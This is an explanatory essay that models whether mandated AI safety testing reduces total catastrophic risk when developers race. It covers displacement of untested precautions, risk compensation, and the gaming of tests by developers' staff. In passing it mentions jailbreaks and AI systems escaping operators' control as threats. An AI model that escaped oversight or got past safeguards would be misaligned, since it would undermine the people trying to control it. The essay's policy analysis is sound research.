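# Whether Mandated Safety Testing Reduces Total Catastrophic Risk When AI Developers Race

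## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Mandated safety testing legally requires AI developers to examine a system for dangerous abilities and failures before they release it. A developer here is a company or state project that builds the most capable ("frontier") AI systems and decides when to release them. Since August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required developers of general-purpose models that pose large-scale risks to evaluate them and deliberately attack them to find weaknesses. The United States has a voluntary federal scheme. The case for testing is that an AI system might help a novice build a biological weapon or escape its operators' control, and it is better to find that out in a laboratory than after release.

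Developers respond to rules, and their response can increase total risk. Suppose a system can cause a catastrophe in two unrelated ways, each with a 5 percent chance, and the required test covers only one of them. To pass, the developer moves engineers onto the tested danger and reduces its chance to 2 percent. That leaves too few engineers on the other danger, and its chance rises to 9 percent. The developer passes the test, but the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 9.75 percent to 10.8 percent. If every developer does the same, the rule makes the world less safe even though they all obey it.

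Care is the effort or resources a developer spends to lower the chance that its system causes a catastrophe. Tested care is the part that a required test measures, and untested care is the rest. A mandate is a safety requirement imposed from outside, with a penalty for not meeting it. Displacement (economists say "crowding out") is a fall in untested care caused by a mandate on tested care. A mandate backfires when the outcome is less safe than it would have been without the mandate. Displacement doesn't always make a mandate backfire. If the neglected danger had risen only to 7 percent, the total would have been 8.9 percent, and the mandate would still have helped, though less than its designers hoped.

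There is decent evidence that a model's test score can stay about the same while its safety outside the test gets worse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of an international review of AI risks, describe a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The tuning made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Unsafe medical advice is far less serious than a catastrophe, however, and nobody in the study was responding to a mandate.

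### How much care a developer takes unprompted

Developing AI carefully takes money, computing power and time. In AI safety, this burden is called the "alignment tax". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term for the speed a developer gives up for safety. How much of this burden will a developer accept if no law requires it to?

The standard answer comes from the economics of accidents. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) uses the example of an accident that would do harm of 100. The table gives his numbers, plus a last column that repeats the calculation for someone who would bear only half the harm. "Expected harm" is the chance of the accident multiplied by the harm it would do.

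| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost plus all expected harm | Cost plus half of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and avoids 5 in expected harm, while high care would cost another 3 to avoid another 2. If x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, and h the harm, society does best at the x that minimises x + p(x)h. Someone who bears only a share s of the harm minimises x + p(x)sh instead. Moderate care costs them 3 and saves them 5s, so it is worthwhile for them only if s is above 60 percent. If s is one half, their cheapest choice in the table is no care. In Shavell's limiting case, an injurer faces no liability and so takes no care.

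In this example, half of the harm (50 out of 100) is an externality, meaning that it falls on others and the developer therefore leaves it out of its calculation. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect large externalities in AI: many harms fall on third parties, they can be hard to trace to a source, and it remains unclear how far existing liability law covers them. The benefits of safety can also go to others. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a company supplying a model to other firms may underinvest in safety because it does not collect the full value its safety work creates.

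Developers do bear some of the harm. A dangerous release can cost a company its users' trust and its reputation, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out, and the people who run the company could be harmed along with everyone else. But a company's financial losses cannot exceed what it owns, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. If the harm in Shavell's table rises from 100 to 1,000, society's totals become 150, 103 and 86, so high care is now the best choice for society. For a company that can lose at most 50, the last column doesn't change, so it still chooses no care. The gap between society's losses and the company's widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

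In practice, care has more than three levels, and each further unit usually costs a developer more than the last. Such a cost is called convex. In Shavell's table, for example, the first five percentage points of safety cost 0.6 each, and the next two cost 1.5 each. The textbook diagram in Harvard's *legal theory* notes on law and economics has the same shape, with a rising line for the cost of further precaution, a falling line for the expected loss, and the best level of care where the combined cost is lowest.

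A worked case, with invented numbers, shows where a developer stops. A system starts with a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do 1 billion dollars of harm. Each unit of care takes one percentage point off that chance, so it avoids 10 million dollars of expected harm. Let x units of care cost x²/2 million dollars in total. At that price, adding a little more care costs x million dollars per unit: 3 million when the developer has already taken three units, 10 million when it has taken ten. Society gains from further care up to x = 10, which leaves a 5 percent risk. Now say the developer itself would lose only 300 million dollars in the catastrophe. Each unit then saves it 3 million, so it stops at x = 3 and leaves a 12 percent risk. In general, a developer adds care until the next unit costs as much as the harm that the developer would itself avoid:

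C′(x) = −p′(x) · L

where C′(x) is the cost of the next unit, −p′(x) is the reduction in risk that the unit buys, and L is the developer's own loss. Putting the whole harm h in place of L gives society's stopping point. Whenever L is smaller than h, the developer stops too early.

This is the basic argument for a mandate. A required minimum of two units would change nothing here, because the developer already takes three. A minimum of eight would cut the risk from 12 percent to 7 percent, provided that the required units are real care and nothing else changes. The second condition is the difficult one, because when tested and untested care draw on the same staff, convex costs mean that more of one makes the other more expensive.

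### Equilibrium

With more than one developer, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) suggest that competing AI teams might reach one by repeatedly reducing their safety a little in response to each other's reductions, until no team gains by reducing it further.

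Suppose two developers each plan six months of checks before release. Either would gain by releasing a month ahead of the other, but neither thinks it worth going below two months. One cuts its checks to five months, its rival cuts to four, and so on until both are at two. This is an equilibrium, which means only that it is stable. Neither developer will cut to one month, because that is too dangerous, or go back to three, because it would lose. Both might well prefer to have stayed at six months, where neither was ahead either.

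The way to judge a mandate is therefore to compare the equilibrium with it to the equilibrium without it. Comparing developers' behaviour just before and just after the law could overstate or understate its effect, because adjustments take time and developers might have changed course anyway.

### Two ways to count total catastrophic risk

Total catastrophic risk is the probability that any developer's system causes a catastrophe, after all developers have responded to the rule. There are two ways to calculate it, and they can give different answers about whether a rule worked.

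The winner-only measure counts only the catastrophic risk from the system that arrives first. Armstrong and colleagues use it because they assume the first true AI will be so powerful that only the winning team's safety matters. The total risk is the sum of each developer's risk multiplied by its chance of winning. If three developers each have a 10 percent risk, the total is 10 percent, whoever wins.

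Under the every-release measure, each released system is a separate chance of catastrophe. The same three developers avoid disaster only if all three systems are safe, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the total risk is 27.1 percent. A fourth developer at 10 percent would raise the total to 34.4 percent, while the winner-only risk would stay at 10 percent. To hold the three-developer total at 10 percent, each developer would have to cut its own risk to about 3.5 percent.

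Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set out the two measures side by side. Write rᵢ for developer i's risk and qᵢ for its chance of winning the race. Then:

- winner-only risk = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ
- every-release risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

To see how they can differ, suppose developer A is careful and leads the race, B is moderately careful, and C is careless. A new rule requires every developer to reduce its risk to 10 percent. A and B already comply, so only C improves. But A also loses its head start because of the paperwork, and all three become equally likely to win.

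| | Risk before | Chance of winning before | Risk after | Chance of winning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 60% | 4% | 33.3% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 10% | 33.3% |
| C | 16% | 15% | 10% | 33.3% |
| **Winner-only total** | 7.3% | | 8.0% | |
| **Every-release total** | 27.4% | | 22.2% | |

The rule raised the risk under the winner-only measure but removed about a fifth of it under the every-release measure. Anyone claiming that testing helps or hurts therefore needs to specify which measure they are using. Several companies currently release frontier systems within weeks of one another, which looks more like the every-release case. The winner-only measure would fit better if one developer pulled so far ahead that later systems no longer mattered.

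The 27.1 percent figure also assumes that the three systems fail independently, which is doubtful. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. If all three systems would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk is 10 percent, and partial overlap puts it between 10 and 27.1 percent. Repeated releases, however, increase the total. A developer that runs an independent 1 percent risk with each release reaches 9.6 percent after ten releases, so the pace of release can matter as much as the safety of any single system.

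Neither measure includes the severity of the catastrophe. This limitation matters when a safety rule encourages risk compensation, in which a developer chooses a more capable or more widely used system because it has become safer. The probability of a catastrophe could then fall while the damage it would cause grows.

### Four kinds of requirement

"Mandatory testing" covers several quite different rules, and each one leaves developers different room to respond.

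A testing duty requires the developer to do a set amount of testing, such as 500 hours of experts trying to break the system. Article 55 is mostly a testing duty. It requires evaluation with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and documented adversarial testing to find and reduce risks. A pure testing duty does not specify what the developer must do about a bad result.

An effort minimum sets the least a developer may put into safety, for example 20 percent of its computing power. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes close to this for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers who sign it recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art in safety methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as "a minimum standard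 of practice", though signing it is voluntary. An effort minimum covers only what a developer puts into safety, so a developer can meet it and still use the computing power badly.

A risk limit requires the developer to show that measured risk is below some level, such as one in a thousand, but lets it choose how to get there, for example by taking more care or building a less capable system. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit limits of this kind. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' own safety frameworks typically don't, and computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. For now, a legal risk limit would have to rely on proxies such as test scores, so the problem of tests missing some risks would arise again. Effort minimums and risk limits are both safety floors, meaning mandates that set a minimum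 level of safety effort or measured safety.

A waiting period requires a developer to hold back a finished system for a fixed time, such as 30 days. The closest American example is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. It directed officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised the framework in August. Developers take part by choice, and the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing. A true waiting period would guarantee only time, because the developer would decide how to use it.

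Much of the existing AI law in American states belongs to none of these four kinds, because it doesn't set a quantity of testing, effort, measured risk or delay. California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Such rules may well change how developers behave by letting outsiders see what they do.

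### Why one developer and a race need separate treatment

A developer with no rivals weighs its own costs against its own losses under a mandate, and its response can be worked out from the shape of those costs. In a race, a competition in which arriving or releasing first brings a large extra reward, a mandate also changes what each developer expects of the others. Requiring three months of testing from only one developer gives its rival a lead. Under a common rule, which binds every developer in the race equally, the same three months may leave the gap between them unchanged.

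Developers can also respond to a common rule by changing speed, an effect that is missing from the single-developer calculation. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when racing labs must all devote a larger share of their resources to safety, they race faster, which offsets part of the gain.

Competition also does not always push developers in the same direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome. The same conditions may even allow more than one outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that would both lose everything in a disaster. In a middle range of danger in the model, racing and holding back are both equilibria, so two identical firms under identical rules could either race or hold back, depending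 on what each expects the other to do.

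## One developer with limited capacity: how a required test can displace other precautions

A developer with no rivals can't lose a race by obeying a testing law, so any harm the law does has to come from inside the company. The most likely source is limited capacity. Few people know how to make a frontier system safer, and preparing for a required test leaves them less time for other precautions. A small model shows when this is enough to make a mandate increase total risk.

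### The model, step by step

Take again a system with two dangers, only one of which the required test covers. Write t for tested care and u for untested care, and let total risk be

R = A·e⁻ᵗ + B·e⁻ᵘ

A is the size of the tested danger when the developer takes no care over it, and B is the same for the untested danger. The factor e⁻ᵗ starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed proportion with each equal increase in t. Half a unit of care removes about 39 percent of the danger, and another half unit removes about 39 percent of what remains.

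R is an index for comparing cases, not a probability, and it can go above 1. (Dividing it by 100 and multiplying the developer's loss by 100 would turn an index of 0.8 into a 0.8 percent chance, and would change none of the choices below.)

The two kinds of care together cost (t + u)²/2. Only the total matters, because the same staff do both jobs. Squaring the total makes the cost convex: a developer that already takes t + u units of care pays t + u per unit for a little more of either kind. Set the developer's own loss from a catastrophe to 1. It then chooses t and u to make this sum as small as possible:

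A·e⁻ᵗ + B·e⁻ᵘ + (t + u)²/2

Take untested care first. A little more of it removes risk at the rate B·e⁻ᵘ and costs t + u per unit, so the developer stops where the two are equal:

B·e⁻ᵘ = t + u

If the developer takes any tested care, the amount follows the same rule, A·e⁻ᵗ = t + u. The developer takes none if A is too small for even the first unit to be worthwhile.

Now a law forces t up. The right-hand side of the rule for untested care rises, so the last bit of untested care costs more than it saves, and the developer cuts u. The cut limits itself, because as u falls the neglected danger grows and care over it becomes more worthwhile. Differentiating the rule gives the exact rate:

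du/dt = −1/(1 + t + u)

This always lies between −1 and 0. Untested care falls, but by less than one for one, so total care goes up.

More care in total doesn't guarantee less risk, because the developer may be swapping valuable care for care of little value. Each unit of extra tested care removes A·e⁻ᵗ of risk. The untested care it displaces would have removed B·e⁻ᵘ per unit, which equals t + u, and the developer gives up 1/(1 + t + u) units of it. So a slightly stricter mandate raises total risk when

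A·e⁻ᵗ < (t + u)/(1 + t + u)

The displacement result depends on the cost of care being convex. If every unit of care costs the same amount c, however much the developer already takes, the rule for choosing untested care becomes B·e⁻ᵘ = c. This rule doesn't depend on tested care, so forcing t up leaves u unchanged. With linear costs, the mandate therefore displaces no untested care and can only reduce risk.

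### Two examples

In both cases, the untested danger is B = 1 and the law requires half a unit of tested care. Only the size of the tested danger, A, differs. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Tested care | Untested care | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.2, no mandate | 0 | 0.567 | 0.767 |
| A = 0.2, mandate of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.888 |
| A = 0.8, no mandate | 0.212 | 0.435 | 1.294 |
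| A = 0.8, mandate of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.266 | 1.251 |

When the tested danger is small, the mandate raises total risk. The tested danger falls by 0.079, from 0.2 to 0.121, but the untested danger rises by 0.199, from 0.567 to 0.766. Total risk rises by about 16 percent, even though the developer takes more care overall than before. With a linear cost of 0.567 per unit, the developer would have started from the same place, but the same law would have lowered the total risk index to 0.688.

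When the tested danger is large, the mandate reduces risk, but only by about 3 percent. In this case, the developer was already spending on both kinds of care before the mandate, and had balanced them so that the last unit of each removed the same amount of risk. Near that balance, trading a unit of one for a unit of the other barely changes the risk, and the developer gives up less than a unit of untested care for each unit of tested care the mandate adds. A small mandate therefore always reduces risk for a developer that was already taking both kinds of care. A developer that takes no tested care may be ignoring a danger that isn't worth its time, and a mandate can then increase risk from the first unit. With B = 1, this happens when A is below about 0.36.

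Raising the requirement does not always reduce risk. In the second example, the index is lowest at a requirement of about 0.585. Above that, further increases displace care that would have reduced risk more than the added care does. At a requirement of 1, untested care falls to zero and the index returns to its starting value of 1.294. Above 1, no untested care is left to displace, so risk falls again unless the developer abandons the project first. In the first example, no requirement, however large, brings the index back below 0.767.

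This generously assumes that the developer has judged the dangers correctly and would suffer equally from both. Suppose the tested danger is really 0.8, but the developer would bear only a quarter of the loss from it. It will then behave as if A were 0.2 and take no tested care. The true index is 1.367 without the mandate and 1.251 with it. The same numbers apply if the developer bears the whole loss but underestimates the danger fourfold. So a developer's neglect of a danger doesn't show that a test for it would be wasteful.

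### Teachers, builders and nursing homes

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out the underlying idea for employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked why employers so rarely tie pay to results, even when they can measure some results well. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers to drill the basic skills on the exam and to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the exam doesn't measure. In the main version of the formal model, a worker's cost is convex and depends only on the total attention given to all tasks, as in (t + u)²/2.

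Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a harsher conclusion than the one above. In their model, if a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's attention to detail, even the smallest bonus for punctuality makes the builder neglect detail completely, so the best contract pays a flat fee. They think this explains why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do, because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

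An AI developer still takes some precautions that aren't tested, because a catastrophe would hurt it too, whereas the builder's pay doesn't depend at all on the unmeasured work. The flat fee also works only because the builder in the model is willing to do some good work without a bonus. The AI counterpart of the flat fee would be to require no test and rely on the developer's own caution. That is reasonable if that caution is adequate, but because of externalities it often won't be.

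Real-world evidence of displacement comes from a very different industry, nursing homes. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied homes after a mandatory scheme began publishing "report cards" on some aspects of their care. Scores improved on the aspects the cards covered and got worse on those they left out. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have shifted effort between aspects of care rather than saved money. This is close to what the model predicts. But the scheme required disclosure without setting a minimum standard, and homes had a commercial reason to raise their published scores, since customers began to respond to them. The study shows that organisations do displace unmeasured quality, but it can't be used to estimate how much an AI developer would.

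### Is testing a cheap add-on?

A required test can displace other precautions only if the two compete for the same resources. If a company can buy the testing without taking time from anyone who does other safety work, the objection fails.

Supporters of mandatory testing say it costs very little. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimates that a high-quality set of pre-release evaluations costs about $235,000. That is 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini, and 0.3 percent of the $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. She adds that testing doesn't rule out other ways of reducing risk. *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, where Wilson worked, puts the cost of testing at less than 0.5 percent of training costs.

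In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) estimates the yearly budgets of two nonprofit testers, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company to do similar work at company salaries. He expects training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing might add a thousandth. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He allows perhaps another 1 percent for later demands such as outside audits. His estimate for testing alone is about a hundred times Wilson's, but the thousandth it adds is close to her percentage because he assumes a much larger training budget.

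*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), a reply on the economics and technology blog *Strange Loop Canon*, accepts much of the argument but objects that the 1 to 2 percent figure holds only if the testing work is "strictly separable" from everything else. The reply argues that this is never true in a real organisation, because people have to coordinate, and that slows the rest of the company. Its example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of some 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent of the staff, but in the reply's view strains the business by far more than that. Compliance work may also put off the very young stars whom the labs want to hire.

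The Facebook example is only suggestive. The reply gives no measure of the strain and concedes that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to justify it. Alexander had already multiplied his figure by ten to cover complexity, personnel and delay, so adding friction to the 1 percent risks counting it twice. The remaining disagreement is over whether testing adds a small amount to the training budget or limits how fast the whole organisation can move.

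Both sides mostly argue about speed, particularly whether the United States would lose ground to China. Comparing the test's cost with the cost of training is a sensible way to judge that, but a poor way to judge whether the test displaces other safety work. Suppose the $25 million pays for 25 specialists for a year and the company employs 100 people with the right skills (both staffing numbers are invented). The test would then use 0.1 percent of a $25 billion training budget but a quarter of the safety staff. If the company can hire 25 more such people at the same price, costs are linear and no other safety work is lost. Otherwise, some of that work goes undone, however rich the company is. The cost estimates don't show whether the company can hire more specialists, because they measure only spending.

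The model can say how much overlap it takes to do harm. Replace the cost of care with

t²/2 + u²/2 + k·t·u

where k = 0 means that the two kinds of care use entirely separate resources and k = 1 gives back the fully shared cost used so far. In the first example, where the tested danger is small, the mandate of 0.5 breaks even at a k of about 0.42. Below that it reduces risk even though it covers the lesser danger. So the supporters of testing don't need perfect separability, and the critics need a fair amount of overlap as well as a poorly chosen test.

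### What happened inside one company

Some of the best evidence on overlap comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The policy is voluntary, so it is only a stand-in for a law. When Anthropic released a looser version, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who had led the work on it, gave a personal account of how the earlier version had worked in *responsible scaling policy v3*. He has an obvious interest in showing that the earlier version needed changing, but he also reports plenty in its favour.

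Karnofsky's example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons without something very like the policy. But the work was closely tied to the company's other operations. Staff had to build filters into the systems that serve customers, keep their running costs low, update them as those systems changed, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, rule on requests for exemptions and get outside partners to run the same filters. Many of the people whose help they needed were busy with other priorities. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

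The policy's effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky thinks it was good that the policy led the company to build up its security capacity faster. But it also concentrated attention on a few measures, above all limits on how quickly data can leave the company's computers, which make it harder to steal a model. He worries that this may have caused underinvestment in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack. If he's right, this is much like the displacement the model describes, in which total care rises but some of the care that isn't required falls. He also warns that a company's safety-minded staff often do the work such policies create, which risks pulling them away from what should be their top priorities.

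Sometimes, though, a requirement makes other care easier. To show that it had met one of its own standards, Anthropic wrote a detailed report on its safeguards. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that gathering everything in one place gave the company a much better idea of where its biggest weaknesses were. In a case like this, k in the formula above would be negative, and more tested care would lead to more untested care. Similarly, in a more general version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding test scores gets stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

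### Why a test might cover the wrong thing

Even with heavy overlap, a mandate backfires in the model only if the danger it tests for is small compared with what the displaced precautions would have prevented, or if the requirement is far too large. It is unclear why a government would choose such a test.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses short invented stories to argue that rules favour whatever officials can easily see and process. In one, a safety researcher is worried about a new model's abilities, which nobody has fully explored. Her manager orders her to work only on getting the model past a federal agency, which objects that the model has become worse at recognising faces with tattoos or heavy piercings. Neither of them thinks the face problem matters much, but approval depends on it. In another, a small lab can't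 get permission to use computing power for a harmless experiment in understanding how models work, while large companies get permission easily because officials designed the forms around their requests.

These are illustrations, as the post stresses, and the first is less one-sided than it looks. The researcher has already spent two months on her worry, with a month of help from a colleague, and has found nothing dangerous. Her manager can't tell whether he is stopping vital work or a fruitless search. A regulator couldn't tell either, which is part of why rules end up covering things like face recognition.

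Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes a more careful argument for a similar worry. A developer that shares the concerns of the people pushing for safety will look for the measures that add the most safety for the resources they require, while one that acts because of outside pressure will look for the measures that best satisfy whoever is applying it. Lawmakers have to choose required measures in advance, partly according to what an outsider can verify, and companies will lobby over the wording. A limit on risk would avoid this problem by letting the developer choose its own measures, but the post argues that such a limit is unrealistic because companies are likely to run risks so high that a government that accepted the risk estimates would take far more drastic action.

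In the model, all required care counts as real care, but people under pressure to pass a test can find ways to pass it without taking real care. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving her geography pupils the answers to a state test to raise her own performance rating. Karnofsky expects staff who think a safety requirement unreasonable to meet its letter and not its spirit. The pressure can also distort the measurement itself. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Karnofsky says he felt that pressure, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. If a developer games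 a test, the required effort still uses staff time but removes little danger, which amounts to a smaller A.

### Ways to limit displacement

The most direct remedy is to require care over the larger danger. In the first example, the mandate of 0.5 left the developer taking 0.766 units of care in total. A law requiring all 0.766 units to go on the larger danger would require the same total care from the developer, and would bring the index to 0.665 instead of 0.888. It would displace nothing, because the developer was taking no care over the smaller danger anyway. But regulators must know which danger is larger and be able to measure care over it. In Karnofsky's experience, targets worked best when they were ambitious but achievable, and he thinks they should also be ones that the company won't later regret. It isn't obvious to him, for example, that making a model very hard to jailbreak on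 a few topics is better than making it fairly hard to jailbreak on many.

Where no good test exists, liability can raise the developer's own loss from the untested danger. In the first example, that loss would have to rise to nearly 1.9 times its original size to keep untested care at 0.567 under the mandate, and the index would then fall to 0.688. But liability is weakest where the potential harm is greatest, because of the judgment-proof problem.

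The third remedy is to pay for testing staff who do nothing else. It applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that an employer who gives easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another can reward the first strongly without drawing effort away from the second. If separate staff did all the required work in the first example, untested care would stay at 0.567 and the index would again fall to 0.688, but without a change in liability. A government could pay outside testers, or it could require developers to fund a team whose members have no other safety duties.

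This works only to the extent that the jobs can be split. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to split them, since one person often controls both the speed and the quality of a piece of work. If new testing teams hire specialists away from developers' own safety teams, those teams will be short of staff instead. Testing also only finds problems, so if outsiders discover that a model is easy to jailbreak, fixing it would still take the company's own engineers and most of the other departments on Karnofsky's list.

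## One developer that builds riskier systems when safety improves

A developer can keep up all its other precautions and still cancel out a safety improvement by building a more dangerous system, an effect called risk compensation. Economists have argued about it at least since Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety, and in 2024 the economist Philip Trammell modeled it for a single AI developer. His model excludes displacement by treating the amount of safety work as already fixed, so the developer chooses only how capable a system to build. Trammell wanted to show what the size of the effect depends on, and he doesn't claim to know whether it is large for AI.

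### How more safety work can lower the chance of survival

Let S be the amount of safety work and C the system's capability, which can also stand for how widely people use it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe ("survival") is

P = e^(−C/S)

At C = 0 the system is harmless and P is 1. More capability lowers P, and more safety work raises it.

The developer's payoff is 0 if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't. Trammell measures capability by what it is worth to the developer, so each unit of C adds one unit of payoff. The constant k is how much better the developer thinks life without the system is than a catastrophe. (It has nothing to do with the overlap k in the previous section.) The developer chooses C to maximise its expected payoff:

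e^(−C/S) · (C + k)

Adding a little capability raises the payoff from survival at the proportional rate 1/(C + k), and lowers the chance of survival at the proportional rate 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until the two are equal:

1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k

If S is below k, even a little capability isn't worth the danger, and the developer stays at C = 0. Otherwise, putting C = S − k into the formula for survival gives

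P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

When k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so survival falls.

When k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 0.607, which means a 39 percent risk of catastrophe. If the safety work doubles to S = 4, the developer chooses C = 3, so survival drops to 0.472 and the risk rises to 53 percent. If the developer had stayed at C = 1, the extra safety work would have raised survival to 0.779 and cut the risk to 22 percent.

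Doubling S halves the survival the developer gives up for a little more capability, so the developer keeps adding capability until C + 1 has doubled from 2 to 4. This means C triples, from 1 to 3. Risk depends on the ratio of capability to safety work, so it rises because capability has grown more than safety work.

The developer is acting rationally by its own standards. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, but would have risen only to 1.56 if it had stayed at C = 1. It accepts a higher chance of disaster because it gets a more valuable system if things go well.

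The result depends on k. If k is 0, meaning the developer considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe, the chance of survival is 0.368 however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, safety work raises survival. Trammell thinks k is usually positive. A developer with a positive k is still the safer kind, since the chance of survival stays above 0.368 at every level of S, even though more safety work lowers it.

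### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell compares safety work to a technology that makes carrots cheaper to grow. Shoppers buy more carrots, but they may buy more or fewer potatoes. Someone who thinks the two vegetables are much the same buys carrots instead of potatoes, while someone who likes a fixed ratio of the two in a stew spends part of the saving on more potatoes.

In the model, the carrots are capability and the potatoes are survival. The developer gains capability by giving up some chance of survival, and safety work reduces how much it has to give up. Raising C from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of survival by 39 percentage points when S is 2, but by only 22 when S is 4. With k = 0, the developer's chance of survival stays the same when safety improves, just as the shopper's potato purchases don't change. With a positive k, the developer is more willing to trade survival for capability,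 so its chance of survival falls when safety improves.

Some safety work instead reduces how much capability a developer must give up for a better chance of survival. Suppose new safeguards raised the probability of survival to 0.779 at C = 1 but did nothing for any system above that level. The developer would then stay at C = 1, because no stronger system would give it a better expected payoff. Trammell therefore recommends, other things being equal, making the system a developer already planned to release much safer, without doing the same for the more capable one it was holding back out of fear.

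### The U-shape

So far, the developer could always gain by adding capability. In reality, more capability eventually costs more than it earns, even if safety is no concern. Trammell represents this with a cap on C. The table uses k = 1 and a cap of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no cap | Survival, no cap | Capability, cap of 3 | Survival, cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
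| 2 | 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.472 | 3 | 0.472 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.417 | 3 | 0.687 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.392 | 3 | 0.829 |

With the cap, survival first falls and then rises as S increases. At S = 1 the system is too dangerous to be worth building, so nobody is at risk. Between 1 and 4, additional safety work leads the developer to build more and more capable systems, and survival falls. At 4 the developer reaches the cap and can no longer offset further safety work, so survival starts to rise. It rises slowly, returning to 0.9 only when S is about 28.5, about seven times its value where survival is lowest.

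Trammell uses flying as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and fewer planes would crash. Early safety improvements led to deaths by making flying common. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because people had little left to gain from flying recklessly.

Trammell acknowledges that the sharp turn at S = 4 comes from the abrupt cap, and that in a smoother version the developer would always respond a little. One reader of the model objected that some AI is useful and poses no threat, so risk should start flat and steepen as capability grows. Trammell tried a survival function of that kind, 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, survival again doesn't depend on safety work. With k = 1, survival still falls, from 0.850 at S = 2 to 0.811 at S = 4, but the drop is less than a third as large as before.

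Safety improvements can therefore backfire only if the developer would rather have no system than a catastrophe, and if fear of a catastrophe keeps the system's capability well below the level the developer would otherwise choose. Trammell expects that the second condition often won't hold, and thinks developers usually offset only part of a safety improvement by building riskier systems, since measured safety improvements mostly do seem to help. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a related but more pessimistic argument that if AI systems are bound to fail eventually, safety measures let them become more powerful first, which makes the failure worse.

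### Why a required test is different

Safety work done by others, such as a published technique for making models more obedient, raises S and leaves the developer free to choose C. A legal minimum on safety effort does the same. A law that forced the developer in the example to raise S from 2 to 4 would lower the probability of survival from 0.607 to 0.472, even if all the required work was useful.

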